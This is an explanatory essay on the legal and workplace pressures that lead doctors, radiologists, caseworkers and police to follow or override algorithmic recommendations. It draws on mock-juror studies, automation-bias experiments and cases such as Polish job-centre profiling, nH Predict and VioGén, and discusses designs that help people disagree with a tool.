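Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that the law would discourage doctors from following an AI that recommends an unusual treatment. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The law compares what the doctor did with standard care.
2. If she gave the standard treatment, she is fairly safe, whatever the AI advised.
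3. If she gave an unusual treatment and the patient came to harm, she is exposed, even if the AI advised it.
4. A doctor who fears lawsuits will therefore use the AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway.

Radiology Business quotes their complaint that "current law incentivizes physicians to minimize the potential value of AI". They didn't expect this to last forever. According to HealthExec, they thought doctors would be able to cite an AI to defend unusual care well before anyone held doctors liable for rejecting its advice.

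Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the prediction on a sample of 2,000 American adults, using a scenario from Price and colleagues. A doctor is choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The usual dose is 900 mg every three weeks and the unusual one is 4,500 mg. The AI recommends one or the other, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and in every version her choice harms the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. After exclusions, 1,356 people remained, with these average ratings:

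| Dose the doctor gave | The AI advised it | The AI advised the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Unusual | 5.09 | 3.87 |

The results only partly fit Price and colleagues' view, which implies that ratings should depend on whether the doctor gave standard care and very little on the AI's advice. Standard care raised ratings by 0.68 points in each column, but the AI's agreement raised them by 1.22 points in each row, nearly twice as much. People thought better of a doctor who gave five times the usual dose on the AI's advice than of one who gave the usual dose against it.

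Price and colleagues may still have read the law correctly. They were writing about legal doctrine, and a real jury would hear experts argue about the standard of care. But a doctor who assumes that giving the ordinary treatment will always protect her may be wrong.

Every version of the experiment includes an AI, so the results can't show whether agreeing with the AI protects a doctor or disagreeing with it hurts her.

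### German doctors judge the same case

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors stood in for the experts German courts appoint.

| What the doctor did | US public | German doctors | German public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the usual dose | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Rejected advice to give the usual dose | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
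| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, they rated accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. So a doctor who gets unusual advice can accept or reject it without much effect on how people judge her, but if she rejects standard advice, she departs from both the AI's recommendation and ordinary practice.

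"About the same" is less precise for the German doctors than for the American public. The estimates allow a difference of up to about 0.4 points in favour of accepting the unusual advice among the public, and nearly 0.7 among the doctors. The doctors also rated accepting the unusual dose as highly as accepting the usual one. A German doctor who worries about what a court's expert will say might, if anything, be safer following the AI.

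The American results that Tacconelli and colleagues describe as a replication show the same pattern as the first study, but a much smaller effect. The AI's agreement raised the American ratings by 1.22 points in the first study and by 0.42 in the second. The two studies recruited people through different survey platforms, so the difference doesn't prove that attitudes changed. Anyone who uses the first study to estimate how much pressure doctors are under should probably cut the figure by more than half.

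### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

Doctors setting a chemotherapy dose are choosing between treatments, whereas radiologists may miss something on a scan that an AI detects. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues studied this problem in a 2025 paper in *NEJM AI*. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results in detail.

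The study had 1,334 participants, none recruited as radiologists. Of these, 652 read about one missed abnormality and 682 about another, either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In both cases somebody was suing the radiologist, and participants had to say whether she had met her duty of care. The researchers randomly varied what people learned about the AI. This is the percentage who sided with the patient:

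| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| The AI missed it too, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0 | 56.4 |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9 | 78.7 |
| The AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8 | 73.1 |

This study has the comparison that the chemotherapy experiments lack. Disagreeing with a correct AI raised the share of people who sided against the radiologist by 16.6 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13.5 for the lung cancer. She was not clearly protected when the AI missed the abnormality too, since the difference between 50.0 and 56.3 percent could easily be chance. In this study, at least, the AI hurt her defense more than it helped. That is nearly the reverse of the order that Price and colleagues expected. It also differs from the survey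 experiments about judges, in which people blamed a judge no more for defying an algorithm than for following it.

Part of this penalty is fair, because a radiologist who has seen a warning has more evidence than one who hasn't, and a careful person would take another look. But juries see a very skewed sample of her disagreements with the AI. If she dismisses 100 flags and is right about 98 of them, those 98 patients have nothing to sue over. The jury hears about one of the other two, and that case makes her look stubborn for dismissing an AI that seems highly accurate.

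Telling people the error rates helps correct this. Bernstein suspects that people tend to think of AI as magic and have more sympathy for the radiologist once they know it makes mistakes, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. For the brain bleed, disclosing the AI's false alarms lowered the share of people who sided against the radiologist to 48.8 percent, which was not significantly different from the share when no AI was used. The effect was much weaker for lung cancer.

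Jurors may be too forgiving here. If half of an AI's flags are false alarms, a flagged scan still has a 50 percent chance of showing a brain bleed, which is a very good reason to look again. The 1 percent figure is a better excuse for a radiologist who agreed with the AI, because a scan the AI had cleared was unlikely to show a bleed.

### Why missing the bleed twice looks better

The same group published a follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026, which had 282 participants and reused the brain bleed case. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist found nothing. In one version she read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and in the other she read it both before and after seeing the flag.

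The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 people (about 75 percent) sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) after two readings. The first figure is close to the 72.9 percent in the earlier study, and the second is close to what a radiologist with no AI could expect.

The radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times, and the patient's brain damage was the same, so participants seem to have been judging how much care she took. They probably thought it careless to look only once after a warning. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* describes another explanation, that a single reading looks like passive deference to the AI. That doesn't really fit, because the radiologist who read the scan once had just contradicted the AI.

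Another limitation is that the experiment changed both the number of readings and whether the radiologist formed her own opinion first, so it can't show which one matters. It also covers only cases where the AI was right. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI had missed the abnormality too.

### How strong the incentive is

The threshold rule gives a rough idea of how the penalty could affect a radiologist who cares only about her own losses. Suppose every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit, and losing one is 100 times as bad for her as ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan. Without an AI, she loses 56.3 percent of the lawsuits, so a missed bleed is on average 56.3 times as bad for her as an unnecessary scan. She orders the follow-up when the chance of a bleed is above 1 ÷ 56.3, or about 1.8 percent. If the AI has flagged the scan,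 she loses 72.9 percent of the lawsuits, and her threshold drops to 1 ÷ 72.9, or about 1.4 percent.

That is a modest change, much smaller than the halving in the bail example. The flag also makes a bleed more likely, which is a good reason to order the follow-up even without the lower threshold. But the calculation uses the percentages from the experiment, while doctors act on the legal risk they believe they face. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, cite research showing that doctors misjudge this risk and that policy changes often don't change their estimates of it. Radiologists may therefore remain afraid even if their hospital reduces the real penalty.

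It is easier to show that doctors fear liability than to show that the fear changes what they do. Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 42 psychiatrists and family doctors for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, and the doctors named legal liability as one of the risks of using AI.

### Keeping or deleting the AI's result

If radiologists follow an AI because a lawyer might later read the file, they should follow it less when the file won't contain the AI's result. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Like Kentucky's bail law, their design is a useful test because the information stays the same and only the consequences of ignoring it change.

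Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw results that they thought came from an AI, but the researchers had written them and had made 12 of the 90 wrong. In one of these sessions, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would be kept in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted.

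| | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary follow-up, when the AI wrongly flagged a healthy patient | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed cancer, when the AI wrongly cleared the patient | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Keeping the AI's result made radiologists more likely to go along with a false alarm. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference for missed cancers was not.

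This evidence is thin. The researchers left out one radiologist, who had partly seen through the cover story and hadn't noticed whether results were kept or deleted. The other five each read eight X-rays with a false alarm, for a total of 40 readings, so a gap of 5.5 percentage points is about two readings. The gap for missed cancers is about one reading out of 20. All six radiologists worked at one site and are among the paper's authors, although the experimenters had misled them about the study's purpose. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could have sued the radiologists over these X-rays, so the experiment couldn't reproduce the fear of liability.

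Wrong AI flags raised unnecessary follow-up by 29 points even when the radiologists believed that nobody would keep a record of them (middle column). Believing that the record would be permanent added only 5.5 points more. If those proportions held in a real hospital, deleting the AI's results would remove about a sixth of the increase, but it would also destroy the evidence a patient needs when the AI was right.

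### Following wrong advice with no lawsuit in sight

In larger experiments, doctors also followed bad advice when they had no legal reason to. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, recruited doctors online to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whatever their label. The doctors saw each patient's result right after deciding whether to treat.

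The doctors gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56 percent of the "less sensitive" ones. On average, about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients went untreated, and six or seven more of them would have recovered with the drug. At the end, the doctors still rated the drug as more effective for the "highly sensitive" group.

In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors gave it to 78 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 percent of the others. They rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100 as 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the right answer was 0.

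Fear of blame can't explain this, because there was no real patient, file or lawyer. It looks like automation bias, but Vinas and colleagues read it more charitably. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and in ordinary practice they are right to rely on established classifications, so following the label was sensible for the first few patients. After dozens of recoveries that didn't fit the label, they had much less reason to follow it, although a doctor who rarely treated one group would also have seen little evidence about that group.

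Experienced specialists also defer to wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

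A doctor who makes the same mistake as an AI may have made it independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors who could see a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent). Doctors who couldn't see the AI's suggestion also matched it in 19 of 47 (40 percent), presumably because the case was misleading for doctors and AI alike. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Not everyone defers to AI, either. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) found that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations, but it cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied on AI very little.

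A hospital that sees its doctors agreeing with a faulty AI therefore can't assume that fear of being sued is the reason, because some of them would probably have agreed without that fear.

### What patients pay for caution

Defensive medicine means changing a patient's care to reduce the doctor's legal risk. Mansi and Riedl distinguish a positive kind, such as ordering extra tests, from a negative kind, such as narrowing a practice and sending patients to specialists. They report that defensive medicine raises health care costs, and that it's unclear whether it improves care.

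An AI that produces many false alarms gives doctors more occasions for positive defensive medicine, which means ordering extra tests to avoid liability. Suppose an AI flags 100 chest X-rays that a radiologist thinks are clear, and two of the patients have cancer. If she trusts her own reading, she misses both cancers. If she orders a CT scan for all 100 patients, she finds both, but 98 people without cancer go through a scan and an anxious wait.

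Ordering the scans may well be right. If a missed cancer does 100 times as much harm as a needless scan, the threshold for scanning is 1 percent, and a 2 percent risk justifies scanning everyone. If it does only 20 times as much harm, the threshold is 5 percent and she shouldn't scan them. The problem is that the patients, not the radiologist, go through the scans. Grayson Baird, who worked on both mock-juror studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for radiologists, and that patients bear the consequences in anxiety, discomfort and further tests.

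Needless scans, unlike needless detentions, are usually discovered. But patients are more likely to feel relieved than wronged, so radiologists still hear very little about these mistakes.

Fear of liability can also make doctors ignore AI. Mansi and Riedl point out that a doctor who expects to be blamed whatever she does may rely on her own judgment alone. Her patients then avoid needless scans prompted by the AI, but the AI also can't catch cancers she misses.

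### What the imaginary trials leave out

All of these mock trials begin after the harm has happened. Tobia and colleagues emphasise that a doctor deciding what to do also has to consider how likely the harm is. Suppose she is confident that the AI's advice is wrong. If she follows it, the patient has a 10 percent chance of serious harm, and she would lose 40 percent of the resulting lawsuits. If she rejects it, the chance of harm is 5 percent, but she would lose 60 percent of the lawsuits. Her overall risk of losing a lawsuit is 4 percent if she follows the advice and 3 percent if she rejects it, so she should reject it even if she cares only about her own liability. The legal penalty for rejecting AI advice matters most when she is only slightly more confident in her own view than in the AI's.

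The participants also decided alone, after reading a short description. Real jurors deliberate together after hearing opposing experts, one saying that any competent radiologist would have heeded the flag and the other that the AI constantly raises false alarms. The lawyers would also dispute the error rates, so a radiologist can't count on the jury hearing only the helpful ones. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, although Tobia and colleagues note that the likely verdict influences the settlement.

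None of the scenarios has a patient suing over an unnecessary scan or biopsy, so the studies measure the legal risk of missing something but not of overreacting. They also don't show whether buying an AI would increase or reduce the liability of a hospital's doctors. The chemotherapy experiments include an AI in every version. The 2025 radiology study has a version without one, but it only covers cases where the radiologist has already missed something, and a good AI might prevent some of those misses.

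Courts may be slower to change than survey respondents. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (2026) cites a legal analysis finding that courts still hold doctors to the existing standard of care, and that relying on AI gives them only limited protection when the outcome is poor. If so, Price and colleagues could still be right about unusual treatments, at least for now.

The standard of care can change. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for failing to use an AI that would have prevented an error. Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as its use became more common. The incentive was weaker in the American replication three years later, although one replication is weak evidence of a trend.

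## How agencies and insurers press staff to follow a score

An employer can get its staff to follow a score while formally leaving the final decision to them. It can require written reasons only from those who depart from the score, set a target for how often staff agree with it, or leave them too little time to form their own view. It can also discipline people whose departures turn out to be wrong, but not those who followed a score that was wrong.

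A few minutes of extra work can be enough to make staff follow a score. Suppose a caseworker has 60 clients in an eight-hour day, or eight minutes for each, and needs ten extra minutes to justify changing a score. If she thinks the score is wrong for six clients, correcting all six takes an hour, which is the time she has for seven or eight other clients. She will probably correct only the worst mistakes, even though nobody has threatened her.

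An agreement target is hardest on the people who are best at spotting mistakes. If a tool is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases and a caseworker corrects all 10, she agrees with it 90 percent of the time. To meet a target of 95 percent, she has to let five mistakes through. A colleague who notices none of them agrees 100 percent of the time and looks better by that measure.

### Five minutes per client in Polish job centres

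From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. It calculated each person's profile from 24 answers, eight from existing records and the rest from an interview. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. The software put about a third of people in the third profile, which shut them out of most of the job centres' programmes, and they couldn't appeal.

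The counsellors who did the interviews could change the profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite early ministry figures that 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed at least one profile, but that counsellors had changed only 0.58 percent of all profiles. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, so this is between one and two changes each. The share of profiles changed was later higher, but still below 4 percent.

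A counsellor could accept the profile without explanation, but to change it she had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, and the software warned her that it registered every change. Interviews were also short, averaging 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question she had to fill in. One understaffed office saw 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, which filled the working day and left no time to write justifications.

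AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Trust in the program seems a weaker explanation, because 44 percent of local job centres told a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work. (Some may have meant that they had little help to offer, whatever the profile.)

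*How Context Matters*, a study of the same program, argues that research on over-reliance has focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected working conditions like these. Sztandar-Sztanderska has since described the Polish staff as over-relying on the program's advice, according to *Human in the Loop*, a 2025 seminar announcement from the Austrian Academy of Sciences.

The override rate alone can't prove that, because counsellors could also disagree by choosing answers that led to the profile they wanted. The program's list of 22 obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so counsellors had to decide which answer to tick for a homeless client. One chose "too much competition" if she thought the main problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to ensure that a homeless client ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score. When a counsellor picks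 answers to get a particular profile, the statistics show no override, even if she disagreed with the profile the program would otherwise have given.

In 2018 Poland's constitutional court ruled against the scheme because the government, not parliament, had decided what data the program would use. The court did not base its decision on whether counsellors were free to disagree. The government then abolished the scheme.

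### Why rejecting a recommendation is harder at the Home Office

The UK Home Office uses a tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends what officials should consider doing next in a case. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that the programme behind the tool saves staff from searching for the next record or action, so they can spend more time on casework.

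Privacy International, a campaign group, has examined internal documents about the tool. Its *Automating the hostile environment* argues that accepting a recommendation takes officials much less work than rejecting one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what will stop officials with backlogs and demanding targets from rubber-stamping the recommendations.

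If the tool wrongly recommends enforcement action against a man who has a right to stay, an official who accepts the recommendation has less time to reverse the mistake than one who wrongly rejects a sound recommendation, even though the wrongful acceptance may do more harm. The longer period for changing a rejection could still be a sensible safeguard, since it gives someone time to notice a wrongful rejection.

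This is a reasonable criticism of the design, but it isn't evidence that officials rubber-stamp recommendations. To judge that, we would need to know how often they reject them and how often they are right to. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* is dated 18 August 2025, and no ruling from the regulator seems to be public.

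### Pay and discipline in the nH Predict lawsuit

In the United States, patients and their families are suing the insurer UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth over a program called nH Predict. They allege that the companies used it to deny cover for post-acute care, such as a stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

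According to the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), federal law blocked several of the claims, but two contract claims survive because UnitedHealth wrote in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the companies broke that promise. A doctor's signature on each denial might not prove that they kept it if the doctor was under pressure to agree with the program.

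The plaintiffs asked for records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its staff. On 9 March 2026 the court ordered the companies to produce these records, going back to November 2017, for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care. UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the records should cover both before and after. If staff who disagreed with the program started getting worse evaluations or lower pay, the records might show it.

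The court hasn't found that this happened. Its order doesn't mention any target for agreeing with nH Predict, and it postpones the question of whether the program decides coverage.

The order does cite a 2024 report by Senate investigators, which said that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That figure did not come from a trial. It also cannot show how much of the increase was due to the program rather than to bringing in naviHealth, or how many of the extra denials were wrong.

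The case is still far from a verdict. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, reset the deadlines for deciding whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone affected. Their expert declarations on that question were due on 14 September. According to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 17 August, the two sides were then arguing over whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a new defence against repaying part of the plaintiffs' premiums.

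### Why Spanish police rarely raise a low rating

Since 2007, police in Spain have used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and a formula adds up the weighted answers to produce a risk level, which determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level, but Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that they keep the automatic result in 95 percent of cases. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that Eticas had limited data.

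If fear of blame were the main influence on these officers, we would expect them to raise the rating often, because an officer who leaves a low rating in place may be blamed for a death, while extra patrols for a woman who turns out to be safe will embarrass nobody. Officers may keep low ratings because they trust the software, lack time, or know there aren't enough patrols. They may also expect people to blame the software instead of them. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports criticism that few officers are trained in gender-based violence and that some follow the software blindly, which sounds more like automation bias than fear of blame.

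Women who receive a low risk rating can still be harmed. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), VioGén rated 83 percent of Spain's 92,000 active cases as facing little risk. About 8 percent of the women at "negligible" risk and 14 percent of those at "low" risk reported being harmed again. Since 2007, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom the system had assessed.

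Lobna Hemid's husband murdered her after the VioGén algorithm had rated her as low risk. The AI Incident Database's *Fatalities Reportedly Occur Despite VioGén Algorithm's Low or Negligible Risk Scores* also describes a review of 98 killings, in which 55 of the victims had a negligible or low rating. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman whose medium rating meant that police would follow up within 30 days, but she was killed before they did.

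The ratings seem to have some value despite the 55 deaths. Women with low ratings made up 56 percent of the victims in the review but 83 percent of the active cases. If the case mix was similar when the killings happened, a woman with a higher rating was nearly four times as likely to be killed as one with a low rating, even though police gave her more protection. Most of the victims still had low ratings because that group is so large.

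This makes it hard to say how often officers should raise a rating. If they raised it for every woman rated low risk, they would reach the 14 in 100 who report further harm, but they would also have to spread the same number of patrols over the other 86. Keeping the score 95 percent of the time could be right if the questionnaire usually captures what matters, but it would be a serious failure if officers often left the rating alone after hearing about a new threat that the questionnaire missed.

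### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people wrongly hold someone responsible for an automated system she had little control over. Its examples come from well-known accidents and the media coverage of them. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, writes that the moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

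A Polish counsellor was in a similar position. The ministry chose the questions, kept the scoring secret until a court ordered otherwise, and gave her more work without hiring enough people to do it. If someone complained about a profile, the ministry could point out that she had been free to change it.

The overloaded prosecutor in the Darrell Brooks case is another possible example. But the term shouldn't excuse everyone who works with a computer. A judge who has time to read the file, understands the score and rejects it has made her own decision, and it is fair to ask her to defend it.

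People can also blame the software or the organisation behind it. June Rodgers, for example, sued the developer of New Jersey's risk tool. In Spain, VioGén receives much of the criticism after a killing. Inside Telecom's *The Algorithm Declared Her Safe, Then Her Husband Took Her Life* quotes Susana Pavlou, director of the Mediterranean Institute of Gender Studies, as saying that the system "kind of absolves the police" of responsibility for assessing what a victim needs. Her opinion of the system is not evidence that any particular officer escaped punishment.

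These cases suggest who is likely to be blamed, though they are too few and too different to prove it. An employee is more likely to be blamed when her name is on the decision, she departed from the score or overlooked it, and her employer can say that the tool was only advisory. The software or its supplier is more likely to be blamed when staff did what it recommended and many similar cases reveal a pattern. Such blame is also more likely when no single employee stands out. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of people helped issue the notices that ended patients' coverage, and the plaintiffs are suing the companies, not those people.

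Following the tool may still protect an employee less than she hopes, as the surveys about judges suggested. Her freedom to reject its advice can help her employer more than it helps her. A European bank that wants to avoid the rules on fully automated decisions needs a person who can change the result. That person also gives the bank someone to blame for a bad result. If she has four minutes per applicant and has to justify every change to her manager, she has very little control over the decisions but carries most of the responsibility for them.

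### The employer's case for discouraging overrides

Employers also have good reasons to want fewer departures from a score. Before Poland's job centres introduced profiling, critics complained that staff decided arbitrarily, that treatment varied by location, and that help went to the people who were easiest to find jobs for. The ministry hoped a standard calculation would fix these problems.

The interviews by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suggest that the critics were partly right. Job centres could earn bonuses for good results, and one manager described telling staff to "pick raisins", meaning to choose the clients most likely to succeed. A counsellor said she ticked "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" for a homeless person who "is dirty and stinks". The ministry told staff in its training materials that they could change a profile if they sensed that a client's attitude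 didn't match his answers. Someone who distrusts the unemployed could easily use that permission to take help away from people she dislikes.

An employer can therefore reasonably ask for reasons when somebody departs from the score. Asking only then also saves time. If the caseworker with 60 clients had to write a two-minute note on each, she would spend two hours a day on notes, but notes on six overrides would take 12 minutes. The employer gets explanations for the decisions that differ from its policy, though it doesn't learn why she agreed with the other 54 scores.

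There is also a strong case for VioGén. The Star reports that it has reduced the number of repeat attacks overall, and AlgorithmWatch says that nobody apart from the far right believes things would be better without it. The published evaluations are fairly positive, although The Markup notes that the researchers have been criticised for working on the tool with the government. Officers can also raise a rating, which gives a woman some protection if the questionnaire misses the danger she is in.

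Pressing staff to follow a score makes sense only if the score is good enough to deserve agreement, and the one Poland used to profile unemployed people wasn't. The state audit office found profiling ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination, AlgorithmWatch reports, because the scoring treated women differently from men and made single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to land in the third profile. The ministry had also adjusted the formula to put about 60 percent of people in the second profile, without estimating anyone's chances of finding work. Because the ministry made the formula hard to override, decisions were consistent, but job centres in almost 350 towns and cities repeated the same mistakes.

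## Arrange the work so that a person can disagree

Many governments let agencies use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 such policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that staff can use their own judgment, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

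Green argues that these oversight policies have two flaws. First, people are mostly bad at overseeing algorithms. They follow wrong advice, reject right advice, and tend to make decisions worse when they override the algorithm. Second, a promise of oversight makes a faulty tool look safe and gives managers and suppliers someone else to blame. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

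Better design can't remove all of this difficulty. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its bad predictions.

Green would therefore require an agency to justify in writing, before it uses the tool, why an algorithm belongs in the decision. The agency would also have to show by experiment, first with lay people and then with practitioners, that people can oversee the tool and decide better with it. The public or an accountable body would then approve or reject the plan. If the agency lacks such evidence, people should decide without the algorithm.

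The demand is sensible, but by default it favours unaided staff, who usually haven't passed a test either. Oversight has also worked in some places. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of child welfare staff in Allegheny County. In one, staff were less likely to follow the screening tool when it displayed a wrong score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In the other, the gap between how often reports about Black and white children went forward was 20 percent under the algorithm alone, and staff judgment cut it to 9 percent.

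### Show a prediction or a recommendation

A recommendation can become a default that is risky to depart from. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this possibility mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Their judge wants what society wants, except that she expects an extra personal loss if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. The damage in their model therefore comes entirely from the recommendation. Albright's judge, by contrast, cares only about her reputation.

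Take the earlier version of the threshold rule that counts only needless detentions as harmful. With 4 units of harm for each of those and 10 for each offence after a release, the judge detains anyone whose risk is above 4 ÷ (4 + 10), or 0.29. If the tool recommends detention, and she expects to suffer a further 10 units if she releases someone who then offends, her threshold drops to

4 ÷ (4 + 10 + 10) = 0.17.

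Now suppose the tool gives 100 defendants a 30 percent risk and recommends detaining all of them. At the hearing, the judge can tell that half have a 20 percent risk and half a 40 percent risk. If she isn't worried about going against the recommendation, she releases the first 50 and detains the others. Ten of those she releases offend, and 30 of those she detains would not have offended, so the harm is 10 × 10 + 30 × 4 = 220. If she is worried, she detains everyone, which is the same result as following the tool without her. That includes 70 people who would not have offended, so the harm is 70 × 4 = 280.

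McLaughlin and Spiess show that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none. Two possible remedies are to recommend detention less often or to have the tool return "don't know" in the middle range. If a "don't know" brings no extra penalty, some version of the three-answer tool does at least as well as both the judge alone and the tool alone. In the example, making no recommendation for the 100 defendants would avoid 60 units of harm.

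Removing the advice but keeping the score may not be enough, because a judge can read a high score as advice to detain. In that case the tool could also withhold middling scores. This gives the judge less information, so it helps only if the pressure to follow the score does more harm than losing that information.

This is all theoretical and assumes that the judge interprets her own evidence correctly. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study didn't. If the tool gave no advice, a judge who jails people for having no telephone would have even less to restrain her. The case for withholding advice is stronger for chest X-rays, where radiologists did worse after seeing a mid-range AI estimate. The pressure to defer may also be weaker than it is in the model. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues in which giving judges the PSA had little overall effect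 on their decisions.

An AI's silence may also affect whether people accept the advice it does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes an online experiment in which participants made a series of personal finance decisions. One group always got an AI's advice. For the other, the AI withheld advice at random, so the advice it gave was equally good in both groups. People who considered themselves experts accepted more advice from the AI that sometimes withheld it, apparently because they found that AI less of a burden. Everyone else tended to accept less.

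These "experts" had rated their own expertise and weren't necessarily professionals. But if confident judges react the same way, a tool that gives no advice on some defendants could make them more willing to follow its advice on the rest. That would be good for judges who ignore sound advice but bad for those who already defer too much.

### Judge first, or see the output first

If a radiologist has to record her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's, the AI can't influence her first look at the scan. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's results straight away, and the others made a provisional diagnosis first.

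Those who judged first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds afterwards. They spent no more time on the task. But when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they had already committed themselves.

The group that saw the AI's results first gained only a little accuracy by agreeing with it, even though the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, because they also followed its mistakes. The order made little difference for findings that could threaten the animal's life, which suggests that the radiologists checked those carefully either way.

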